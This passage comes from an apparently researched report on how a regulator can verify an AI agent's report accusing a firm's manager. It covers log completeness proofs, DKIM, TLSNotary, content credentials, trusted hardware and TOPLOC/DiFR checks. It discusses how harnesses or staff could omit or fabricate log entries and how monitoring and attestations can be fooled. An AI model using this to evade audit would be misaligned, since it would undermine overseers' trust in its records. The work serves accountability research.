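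The owner may also fail to retrieve receipts that exist. If the log contains twenty matching receipts and returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. This can happen without any dishonesty, because Rekor, the public log that Figuera uses as a reference, may not be able to search for the token's hash without extra software, or because the owner may search the wrong log. To reduce the risk, the owner could download the whole log and search it, have services send receipts to several logs, or use a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete. Sello doesn't require any of these measures, but Figuera advises those who need evidence for a regulator to plan for one of them.

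The biggest practical obstacle is the protocol's adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera says that services have no incentive to issue receipts because no law requires them and no customers ask for them. A legal mandate could change that, as could a payment system that settles only transactions with receipts.

Figuera also says that none of the seven rival systems surveyed has the kind of service-side signature Sello uses. This may be too strict, because by Figuera's own description one of them, Signet, lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key. Most of the others leave signing to the agent's platform or to a gateway or proxy on the operator's side.

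#### When the owner is the accused

Sello is meant for an owner who wants to check on an agent, so the owner holds the decryption key, even when the agent's report accuses the owner. At the building firm, the manager could refuse to decrypt the receipts, or delete the key and make them permanently unreadable. Decrypted copies from the firm would not be conclusive either, because the register signed only the encrypted version.

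The regulator could still learn something without the key, because the service's key identifier and the hash of the token are not encrypted. If the agent included that hash in its report, the regulator could find the receipts, count them and see which services had signed them. The firm would then find it hard to claim that the agent never contacted the register.

Even a decrypted receipt contains only hashes of the request and the response. To find out what was on the register's page, the regulator needs a copy from the agent's log, the firm or the register. It can confirm that the copy is genuine by hashing it and comparing the result with the receipt, but if no copy survives, it can't recover the page from the hash. An agent that expects its report to be disputed should therefore attach the pages and emails it relies on, not just their hashes.

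Figuera also describes a possible extension in which the service would encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key as well as the owner's. The regulator could then decrypt it without the firm's help. Nobody has built this yet, and the regulator would still have to get the underlying documents separately.

### Why a self-written log cannot prove completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026) proves that no amount of signing can show that a log's writer left nothing out. The paper deals with claims that operators make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email".

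An auditor cannot check that sentence as it stands. Zhao requires a claim to specify a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. In the paper's example, the claim becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 was covered by a *grant*. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The relevant records are the agent's log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

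The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule for reaching the verdict is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The proof compares two possible histories of the same month, w₁ and w₂. Let R(w) be the records that history w leaves behind, and suppose that

R(w₁) = R(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂.

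The rule reads only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong for w₁. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

A sound rule that uses only the agent's log can never return "supported". For any history in which the claim is true, there is another that differs only in that the agent also sent one email without a grant and the harness did not log it. The claim is false in the second history, but the two logs are identical byte for byte, so the rule must return the same answer for both.

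Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't reveal entries the harness left out, because the harness computes them from the entries it did write. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's side records that a person approved an email, the log could be identical even if nobody had approved it. An approval has to appear in a record that the agent's side does not write, and the approval must cover the particular recipient and attachment.

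These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a gateway log supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. The proof also concerns what records could show in principle, and Zhao has not tested the method on real logs.

#### One violation is enough

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with four invented emails:

| Email | Records | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server's log shows that a user approved a grant, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. | Meets the policy |
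| tx-23 | The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, and the gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete and has no grant for it. | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
| No number | The gateway delivered a fourth email from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

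One well-documented act can disprove a claim of compliance even if other records are missing, as the email tx-23 does with the claim about March. Proving compliance takes a complete set of records. For March, the auditor would have to match every email in a complete delivery log with a grant.

The lost server log is a record-keeping failure that an auditor can report, but it does not show that the email lacked a grant. Zhao warns that something missing from the record may still have existed.

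### "He ordered this" and "nobody approved this"

The agent's report to the safety regulator says that the manager ordered a backdated certificate. Suppose the firm's safety officer is allowed to approve late certificates, and the report also says that nobody approved this one. The regulator needs different evidence to check each statement.

The claim "He ordered this" is about a single event. If the company that hosts the mailbox confirms that the request left the manager's account on 24 March, the regulator can establish that someone sent it from that account, even if other entries are missing.

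The regulator may still need the rest of the records to understand a single email. Under the email policy in Zhao's example, an email without a grant is a violation whatever else the records contain. But judging an accusation of backdating depends on context, such as the inspector's explanation. A single genuine email can disprove the manager's claim never to have written about the date, but may not prove the accusation.

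An agent that reports "Nobody approved this" can know only that it found no approval in the places it searched. The safety officer may have approved the certificate by phone or in an email the agent couldn't access. To confirm the statement, the regulator would need a record in which any valid approval had to appear, and evidence that this record was complete for the period. If the firm has no such record, the regulator can't determine whether the statement is true.

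Toraman requires verification software to distinguish between a claim that nobody made, a claim for which it received no acceptable evidence, a question that does not apply, and evidence that doesn't settle the matter. The regulator should therefore report that it has received no acceptable evidence of an approval, which is a much weaker finding than that no approval exists.

Entry 7 raises the same problem. The register's page showed no certificate. A signed receipt could prove that the register returned that page, but not that its staff had entered every certificate they had received.

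By contrast, one relevant message that the agent never opened is enough to contradict the report's statement that the agent "reviewed the manager's correspondence". To support that statement, the regulator would need the mail host's record of which messages the agent opened and a complete list of the messages in the mailbox.

### If the record keeper can invent entries

Zhao's model assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions but never record one that did not happen. This is plausible when a firm is defending its own compliance, because it has little to gain from inventing violations. It is a poor assumption when the log supports an accusation. A colleague with access to the harness could add a false email to incriminate the manager, or the firm's owners could do so to justify dismissing him. The agent could also add false entries if it can write to its own log.

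The result about completeness does not depend on this assumption. If entries can be invented, the regulator has to consider more possible histories, so a log that could not support a claim before still cannot.

A single log entry is strong evidence against a claim only if an independent party also recorded the event. Entry 3 may be in the log because the manager sent the email or because someone made it up. If only the harness recorded it, the log would be the same in both cases, and a reader could no more determine whether "he ordered this" is true than whether "nobody approved this" is.

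Even the verdict on tx-23 becomes doubtful if log entries can be false. The gateway shows that the email went out, but Zhao relies on the agent's own log to show that the agent sent it. An employee might have sent the email from the shared account and added a log entry to blame the agent. Without another record identifying the sender, the email would be undecidable, like the fourth one. Zhao's recommendation that the gateway record which program sent each message would help here too.

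The regulator can look for inventions and omissions together by comparing the harness's log with an outside record in both directions:

- If an event is in the outside record but not in the log, the harness omitted it.
- If an event is in the log but not in the outside record, someone may have invented it, provided that the outside record is complete.
- If both contain the same event, a forger would have had to deceive or corrupt the outside party as well.

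Completeness matters more here because the regulator needs it to expose a false accusation as well as to confirm compliance. Suppose services had adopted Sello and the regulator found no receipt for entry 7. Someone might have made up the register's page, but the register might also not issue receipts, or the log might have failed to return this one.

An outside custodian offers limited protection against fabricated records. Emirdag's draft requires the operator to keep the signing key in tamper-resistant hardware, separate from the capture software. This makes the key harder to steal, but the hardware will sign a false record if the capture software submits one. Like the holder of a checkpoint, the custodian can only stop someone from adding a false record to the chain afterwards.

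Someone could also frame the firm by making its log look incomplete. Suppose the regulator receives the firm's eight entries and, separately, an anonymous file presented as a checkpoint for nine. A careless reader might conclude that the firm deleted an entry. Toraman therefore requires that a checkpoint without a verified signature never count against the log. He reports that the verification programs already released for the format break this rule.

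Under the same draft, anyone with a key that the reader trusts can also add records to the end of another party's chain under a new agent name, and none of the draft's checks on the chain will detect it. The regulator would need a separate list of the agents allowed to write to the firm's log.

Independent records can also describe an act correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. In Zhao's model, an approval from a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own, but a colleague may have used the manager's account, and the agent also had access to the mailbox. The host's log could distinguish the agent's messages from the manager's if the agent used its own token, but might not if it logged in with the manager's password.

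## Tracing an email, a web page or a file back to its source

The accusation against the manager depends on the email in entry 3, the certificate in entry 5 and the register page in entry 7. An independent record of each would be the best evidence, but the mail host may refuse to provide one, and the register may not keep copies of the pages it served on 2 April. The regulator can sometimes check an input using data that came with it. Many emails carry a signature from the sender's side, and some PDFs carry one from their author. Web pages normally have no signature, so the harness has to gather the proof during the visit.

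### The email: a signature from the sending domain

*DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM) is a standard for signing email, which mail providers use to filter out spam and forged senders. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out how it works. When the manager's email leaves the firm, the mail server does the following:

1. It puts the body of the message into a standard form, for example by ignoring blank lines at the end, and hashes it.
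2. It chooses which headers to sign. The "From" line is compulsory, and the standard strongly advises signing others such as the date and the subject.
3. It hashes those headers together with the body hash, and signs the result with the domain's private key.
4. It adds a new header with the signature, the body hash, the list of signed headers, the domain's name and a *selector*, a label that shows which of the domain's keys it used.

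The domain publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. To check the message, the regulator looks up the key under the domain and selector, recomputes the body hash and verifies the signature. If someone changed the date the manager asked for, the body hash would no longer match. Attachments are part of the body, so the signature normally covers them. However, a signer can limit the signature to the first part of the body, and anyone can add text after that point without invalidating the signature.

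A failed check does not prove forgery, because mailing lists and relays sometimes alter messages on the way, which breaks the signature. Crocker and colleagues therefore tell mail systems to treat a message with only failed signatures like an unsigned message.

The regulator needs the original message with all its headers to check the signature. A printout isn't enough, and neither is the text a mail tool passes to an agent, which often leaves out most headers. A harness that logs the raw message preserves the signature for later.

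In the building firm's case, even the raw message may lack a signature. The agent found the email in the manager's own mailbox, and mail programs usually save a sent message without the signature that the server adds when sending it. The regulator would probably have to ask the inspector for the copy he received. An email that the inspector sent to the manager, such as one explaining the date, would normally arrive with a signature from the inspector's domain.

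#### The domain and the person at the keyboard

A valid signature means that the firm takes responsibility for the message, but it doesn't identify the author. An email from the manager's account would get the same signature if a colleague or the agent had sent it. If the firm runs its own mail server, an administrator can send a validly signed message from any address at the firm. Large mail providers usually prevent one customer from using another's address, so their signatures are better evidence of which account sent the message. DKIM doesn't require this restriction, so it depends on the provider's rules.

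The signature doesn't establish the date either. The sender's software fills in the date, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed it since the email was signed. Someone with the firm's private key could write an email in May, date it 24 March and sign it. The inspector could detect this if their mail host recorded when the message arrived.

A signed copy from the inspector's own mailbox is better evidence than one from an informant, because the signature can cover the "To" line but not the address to which the server actually delivered the message. A colleague with the manager's password could put the inspector's address in the "To" line and have the server deliver the email only to himself. He would then have a signed message that the inspector had never seen.

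#### Old messages and old keys

If the regulator receives the email in June, the domain may have replaced its key by then. M3AAWG (2019), an industry group that works against email abuse, recommends doing so at least every six months. The domain usually then removes the old public key from the DNS, so anyone who tries to verify an old message finds no key. Crocker and colleagues advise mail systems to verify messages promptly and state that archiving is not one of DKIM's goals.

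Some old keys survive in private collections. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes an effort to save keys that domains have replaced, because nobody else keeps track of them. The project's website, Proof of Email's *DKIM Archive*, lists about 1.19 million keys from some 408,000 domains. Volunteers contribute domains and selectors from their own Gmail accounts, and the site fetches each key from the DNS and timestamps it. A small building firm's keys may well be missing.

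The harness could avoid this problem by looking up the key on 2 April and logging it with the email. The regulator would then have to trust the harness's copy of the key, unless an archive or another recipient of the firm's mail had saved the same one.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers this lasting proof harmful. Mail servers need a signature only for the minutes or hours that a message takes to arrive, but the signature stays in the mailbox for years. Anyone who steals the mailbox can use the signatures to show that the signed messages are genuine. Specter, Park and Green explain in *KeyForge* that this makes stolen email more useful for blackmail and easier to sell. Email users never asked for such proof, and most don't know that their messages carry it.

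Green proposes that providers replace their keys often and publish the old *private* keys. Anyone could then sign a message with an old key, so an old signature would no longer prove anything. In a discussion among DKIM specialists, Brandon (2020), in *DKIM key rotation best practice*, described publishing the keys as "a mechanism for plausible deniability". diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, announced a tool that automatically replaces a mail server's keys and publishes the old ones.

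Critics reply that journalists and investigators need a way to check leaked emails, and that lasting signatures also protect people against forgeries. Someone could use a published key to make a fake that convinces people who don't know the key is public. Green answers that anyone who wants provable email can sign it deliberately with other software.

The argument matters for agents' reports because the accused could use a published key to disown a genuine email. If an outside witness countersigned a log containing the email before the key became public, the signature is still good evidence, just as with a stolen signing key. Green acknowledges this exception but thinks it matters little for stolen mail, because a thief typically takes years of old messages at once. It does give useful protection against a later denial, though, when an agent logs emails as it reads them.

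#### 22,000 verified emails out of 129,000

A mailbox often contains some messages that DKIM can verify and some that it can't. In 2021 The Washington Post obtained a portable drive that purportedly contained data from a laptop of Hunter Biden, President Joe Biden's son, and asked Green and Jake Williams, a security specialist, to examine it separately.

The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that two experts together verified nearly 22,000 of the drive's nearly 129,000 emails (about 17%) by their cryptographic signatures. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but people had damaged key files while handling the drive, and some of the evidence that could have revealed tampering was missing, so they could not reach a firm conclusion about most of the drive's contents.

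The verified emails are not evidence that the rest are genuine, because someone could easily hide a false email among thousands of genuine ones. An email without a valid signature is not suspicious for that reason alone, since it may be a sent copy that was never signed, or the key needed to check it may have disappeared.

The Post also checked emails against outside information. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Hunter Biden rented, bank documents obtained by Senate investigators confirmed others, and reporters checked some messages with their other recipients. If no signed copy of the manager's email exists, the regulator can likewise ask the inspector or look for a reply that refers to the request.

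### The web page: shared keys leave no proof

The agent loaded the register's page over *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the encryption protocol used for web addresses that begin with "https". TLS lets the harness check that it is connected to the register and that nobody altered the page on the way. But the harness can't use the TLS connection to prove this to the regulator.

When the connection opens, the register's server identifies itself to the harness by presenting a certificate and signing part of the opening exchange. The two then calculate the same secret session keys, which the server uses to encrypt the page and attach an authentication tag. As in Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme, anyone who can check such a tag can also make one. The harness could therefore encrypt a page it made up and give it a valid tag.

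The register signs only the opening exchange, not the page. Even a complete recording of the session, with its keys, would show at most that the harness had contacted the register. The regulator could not tell whether the page had never contained a certificate or someone at the firm had edited it out. A screenshot has the same weakness and is even easier to fake.

#### How TLSNotary and DECO split the key

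TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol developed at Cornell University, get around this by adding another party to the session, which TLSNotary calls a *notary* and DECO calls a *verifier*. The harness and the notary act as a single client, and neither has the complete session keys while the page arrives.

In an ordinary session, the harness chooses a secret number c and the server chooses s. Both use a public point G on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to compute cG from c but practically impossible to recover c from cG. The harness sends cG and the server sends sG, so both can compute the shared secret csG. In the split version, the harness chooses a, the notary chooses b, and the harness sends (a + b)G to the server. The shared secret is then

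s(a + b)G = a(sG) + b(sG)

The server computes the left side as usual and needs no special software. On the right side, the harness can compute only a(sG), and the notary only b(sG). A simplified version of the session continues as follows:

1. The harness and the notary turn their two halves into shares of the session keys. They use *secure two-party computation*, which lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.
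2. They jointly encrypt the harness's request, and the notary does not learn what it says.
3. The register returns the encrypted page. The harness still has only its own share of the keys, so it cannot make a valid tag for a different page.
4. The harness commits to the encrypted page, for example by sending the notary a hash of it.
5. The notary releases its share. The harness decrypts the page and checks the tag.

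The harness now has the complete keys and could forge a page, but it's too late, because a forgery would not match the commitment.

In TLSNotary, the notary can sign a statement about the session without having seen the page. The harness later reveals all or part of the page to the regulator, who checks it against the notary's statement. DECO centers on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the verifier of a fact without revealing anything else. A bank customer could prove, for instance, that their balance exceeds a given sum without disclosing the balance. Only the verifier takes part in the session, so anyone else has to rely on the verifier's word.

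#### Trust, cost and deployment

The regulator has to trust the notary. If the notary and the firm work together, they have both shares of the keys and can forge any page, so proofs from a notary that the firm runs are worthless as evidence. The regulator could run the notary itself and then would not need to trust anyone else, but its server would have to be online whenever an agent needed to prove a page's source.

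The main advantage over Figuera's Sello receipts is that the register's operator does not have to cooperate or even know about the proof. But the harness must arrange the proof before it loads the page, because it can't notarize the page afterwards.

Selective disclosure can mislead here, as it can with a log. The harness might reveal the line "no certificate found" and withhold a notice that the register is three weeks out of date. If the page is used to support an accusation, the regulator should insist on seeing all of it, along with the request, which shows whether the agent looked up the right number.

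Two-party computation transfers a lot of data. TLSNotary's documentation has given a figure of about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte the client sends and 40 KB for each kilobyte it receives. A 1 KB request for a 100 KB page would therefore transfer about 39 MB. DECO reports that generating a proof took between about 3 and 13 seconds in its sample applications. This would be practical for the one page that supports an accusation, but not for every page an agent reads.

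In one variant, the notary relays the traffic and records the encrypted page. The harness then proves what the recorded data contain once decrypted. This avoids most of the joint computation, but it assumes that the firm can't interfere with the connection between the notary and the register.

Neither system is a routine part of agent software. In 2025 TLSNotary's developers were still releasing early test versions and warned against using them in production. Those versions worked only with TLS 1.2, although many servers default to the newer TLS 1.3. Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, took over DECO in 2020 and in 2025 offered institutions a test environment for it. Several start-ups sell related services, mainly for blockchain applications.

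TLSNotary and DECO are seldom worth the effort for a public register page. The regulator can open the page, or the harness can have a public web archive save a copy on the day. That copy would be an independent record, although a website may show an archive and an agent different versions of the page. TLSNotary and DECO are more useful for pages behind a login, which an archive can't reach, such as a bank statement or a supplier's order history.

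### The file: signatures, credentials and metadata

#### Document signatures

If the inspector signed the certificate digitally, the PDF contains a signature over specified parts of the file and a digital certificate that links his public key to his name. PDF software often saves later changes by adding them to the end of the file, so the regulator can still recover the signed version. The regulator should check how much of the document the signature covers, because someone may have added a page after the inspector signed. A picture of a handwritten signature offers none of this protection, since anyone can paste it into another file.

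The signature ties this version of the certificate to the inspector's key. But unless the PDF includes a trusted timestamp, the signing time comes from the inspector's own computer. Even with a timestamp, he could wait until 24 March to sign a certificate dated 3 March, and the signature would still be valid.

#### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed a standard for documenting the history of photos and other files. A camera or editing program embeds a signed *manifest* in the file, which can record how the file was made, who edited it and whether AI was involved. These records are known publicly as "content credentials". The standard also allows manifests in PDFs, though its main users include camera makers and news organizations.

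In the building firm's case, if the inspector photographed the scaffold on 3 March, signed content credentials on the photo could support the manager's account that the inspection took place that day and only the paperwork was late.

Canon, which announced an authentication system for news organizations in 2026, warns that the capture time in the manifest comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. Its system also adds timestamps from outside authorities.

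Credentials are also easily lost. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* points out that the chain of evidence breaks if someone removes the metadata or edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard. According to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*, social media platforms strip credentials from uploaded photos. Missing credentials alone therefore don't make a photo suspicious.

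#### The Nikon Z6III: valid signatures on false photos

A camera can also sign a photo it should have rejected. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added content credentials to its Z6III camera. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack did it. He had two Z6III cameras and turned on signing in only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used its multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one image. He used the photo from the card as the first frame and shot the second with the lens cap on, so it was black. The camera signed the combined image, which passed an online verification tool.

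Horshack later had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. He encoded the image in Nikon's own file format and inserted it through the same mode. The camera then produced an exact digital copy with a valid signature.

In both cases, the signing software accepted an input without checking where it came from, so he did not need to break the cryptography or steal a key. An agent's harness could make the same mistake by signing whatever text a faulty or hijacked tool returned.

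PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate issued for it. Normally a C2PA signature can outlast its certificate. According to the C2PA security guidance, trusted timestamps allow revocation of only some of the signatures made with a key, such as those made after the key was stolen. But the Z6III's software had the flaw from the day the service launched, so no earlier signatures were safe to keep. Photographers who had used the camera honestly also lost the proof for their pictures.

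Revocation also failed to stop the false images at first. A camera could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. The available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's images still passed. When he made the tools check, they rejected the images. A regulator who receives a signed photo should therefore confirm that the verification software checks for revocation, and repeat the test later if the photo matters to the case.

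#### A PDF with no signature or credentials

Most certificates from small firms probably have neither a signature nor content credentials. The regulator can still look at the PDF's *metadata*, which usually includes when the file was created and last changed, which program made it, and sometimes an author's name. This information comes from the computer that wrote the file, and anyone can change it with free software. Courts have caught some careless forgers by checking metadata, but it is more useful for exposing them than for proving that a file is genuine.

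A file's creation date can be accurate and still differ from the date the document was written. If the metadata of the scaffold certificate give 24 March as the creation date, the inspector may have written it that day, or he may have filled in a paper form on 3 March and scanned it three weeks later.

Better evidence may exist outside the file. If another company hosts the firm's shared file store, that company may have recorded which account uploaded the PDF and when. If the inspector sent the certificate by email, the DKIM signature on his message probably covers the attachment, which would tie the PDF to his domain even though the file is unsigned. The regulator can also ask the inspector for his copy and compare the hashes, although a mismatch may only mean that someone opened the file and saved it again.

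If none of this is available, the log and its checkpoints cover the PDF only from 2 April, and the regulator must ask the inspector what happened to it before then.

### What each input can prove

| Input | What the regulator can establish | Who can supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email from the manager's "Sent" folder | Usually nothing beyond the harness's own record | The mail host, from its records |
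| Inspector's copy of the email, with a valid DKIM signature | The firm's domain signed this text and these headers | The inspector supplies the message, and anyone with the domain's public key can check it |
| Author of the email | Which account or device sent it, and perhaps who had access | The mail host and the people with access to the account |
| Register page from an ordinary TLS session | Nothing about its content | The register, or a web archive that saved a copy |
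| Register page with a TLSNotary or DECO proof | The register's server sent this page in reply to this request | The harness, with a notary independent of the firm |
| PDF with a digital signature | Someone with the inspector's key signed this version | Anyone who has the file and trusts the issuer of the signer's certificate |
| Photo with content credentials | A device or program with a certified key signed it | Anyone with verification software that checks for revocation |
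| PDF with neither | The file has not changed since the checkpoint, and perhaps who uploaded it and when | The holder of the checkpoint, the file host and the inspector |

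## Proving which model wrote the report and what was in its context

Even if the mail host confirms the manager's email and a notary confirms the register page, the regulator still doesn't know whether the model received either in full, or whether that model wrote the accusation. The harness's log lists what the tools returned, which can differ from the text that reached the model.

### The logged input and the text the model processed

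A model's *context* is all the text it can use when it produces the next word, and the *context window* is the limit on that text's length. When an agent's work no longer fits in the window, the harness or the model's provider has to leave something out.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that keeps every tool result on file but shortens older results before passing them to the model. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness leaves only the four newest results intact and cuts long older ones to their beginning and end. In one run, the model received 512 characters of a 26,684-character result. Lewis deliberately used small windows, and with the smallest, the harness shortened results in 140 of 169 runs. At the building firm, a long email thread could look complete in the log even though the harness had cut the inspector's explanation from the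 middle before the model saw it.

Providers also change the context on their own servers. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude, so the harness's copy of its request would still contain the cleared results. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that replaces earlier messages. Codex can receive an encrypted item in place of its history. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a regulator who obtained it could not tell how much of the manager's email was left.

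Operators and providers add text too. An operator usually writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's message. Many agents also store *memories*, notes from earlier conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how memories affected six models answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Across 3,000 trials with fixed search results, a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Hagar did not study accusations, but a memory such as "the manager cuts corners on safety" could plausibly affect how an agent interprets an odd date. None of the eight entries in the firm's log would reveal such a memory.

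Some additions to a model's context are easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the limit an operator sets on a model's reasoning becomes part of the prompt. Some Claude models also keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while others drop it.

### What the record has to contain

To reconstruct what the model worked from, the regulator needs four things for each query:

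- The exact sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. It includes the system prompt, memories, summaries and any markers the software puts between messages.
- The model and its version, ideally with a hash of its *weights*, the numbers that training has set. A name is not enough, because a provider can change the model behind it.
- The sampling settings, which control the role of chance in the choice of each token.
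- The tool schemas, meaning the names, descriptions and parameters of the tools as the model received them.

Hagar's software, TRACE, comes close to this. It saves the complete context before each query, the request sent to the provider, the tool definitions and the history of each memory. But it runs on the researcher's side, so it cannot record changes the provider makes afterwards. For a model on a remote server, only the provider can supply the final token sequence. The provider could return a signed hash of the sequence with each answer, and the harness could store that hash in its log.

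A record of the context also doesn't show which parts the model used. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that logs which documents and versions an agent received, lets the agent decide whether to act on them.

So far the regulator would be taking the record keeper's word for all this. The regulator can check it with protected hardware, a second run of the model or a mathematical proof.

### Attested execution in protected hardware

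A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe one that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the administrator never has, and it detects tampering. It also encrypts the connection between processor and GPU.

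An operator could use such a machine to produce evidence for the regulator as follows:

1. When the protected system starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software creates a signing key inside the protected memory.
3. The processor signs a statement, called a *quote*, that contains the measurement and the public half of the key. The GPU issues a similar report about itself.
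4. For each query, the software signs hashes of the model's weights, the tokens it received and the text it produced.
5. The regulator traces the signatures on the quote and the GPU report back to Intel and NVIDIA, compares the measurement with the hash of software that someone has examined, and checks the signature on the accusation.

The software needs its own key because the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start, not the queries that came later.

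If every check passes, the regulator has good evidence that known software ran the stated model on this context and produced this accusation. The regulator has to trust the chip makers and whoever examined the software for errors. A harness outside the protected area can still supply an invented email, and the software will sign it just as the Nikon camera signed the flying pug. Running the harness inside the protected area helps, but its tools still bring in material from outside.

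The protection slows a model only slightly if the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a speed loss of about 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, and 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. They did not test whether the protection works, and they left out the time that attestation takes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) added attestation to a protected system and measured no further slowdown.

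In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases forge attestations. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. The regulator should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a server in the manager's own office, and more to one from a data center that nobody at the firm can enter.

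### Running the model again

Without protected hardware, the regulator could run the model again on the recorded context and compare the two reports. The reports may differ even if everyone is honest, because computers can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

A computer that rounds its results can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. Suppose it keeps only four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. The same thing can happen on GPUs, which keep more digits but add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

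A model gives every possible next token a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when the top scores are close, a tiny difference in them can change which token is chosen. The model then continues a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

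Developers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the calculations. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, have adopted such a method. *EigenAI* (2026) checks outputs by exact comparison, which works only if honest runs match bit for bit. But the regulator may not have the provider's equipment, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model, input and random seed can give different outputs on different GPUs. In most cases, the regulator needs a check that tolerates small differences.

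#### TOPLOC: comparing the model's internal numbers

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the numbers inside the model instead of its final text. These numbers are called *activations*, and the last layer of the model Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them for each token. The method works like this:

1. While the model writes, the provider takes the activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens and selects the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least.
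2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into another copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.
4. The verifier compares the new activations with the stored ones. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a number that gives its scale, or if the finer differences exceed set limits.

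Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, the lowest count was 67. The method also distinguished all four tested models. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, it took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds.

Hidden instructions to accuse the manager would probably show up the same way. But Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. The check could miss one altered digit in the manager's email, so a signed hash of the tokens is better evidence of the exact wording.

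TOPLOC also can't prove that the model wrote the report. A colleague could write a false accusation by hand, run the model over it and record the activations. The verifier's numbers would match because the model did process that text. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof that someone can reconstruct the calculation, which is different from proof that the model generated the answer.

#### DiFR: repeating the random choices

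Karvonen and colleagues address this problem by recreating the element of chance. If the model gives token *i* the score ℓᵢ, many programs add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The program then picks the token with the highest total, zᵢ. It computes the noise from a starting number called the *seed*, so a verifier who has the seed can compute the same noise and should nearly always get the same token.

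For each token in the report, the verifier subtracts that token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if the verifier's choice matches the report's, and small if rounding changed which of several close totals was highest. A large difference means the model would not have chosen that token with this seed.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the method detected large deviations, such as a wrong seed or a heavily compressed version of the model, after 100 to 500 tokens, and subtler ones after thousands. An accusation written by a person instead of the model should be at least as easy to detect as a wrong seed, although the researchers did not test this. A two-sentence report may be too short for a reliable result.

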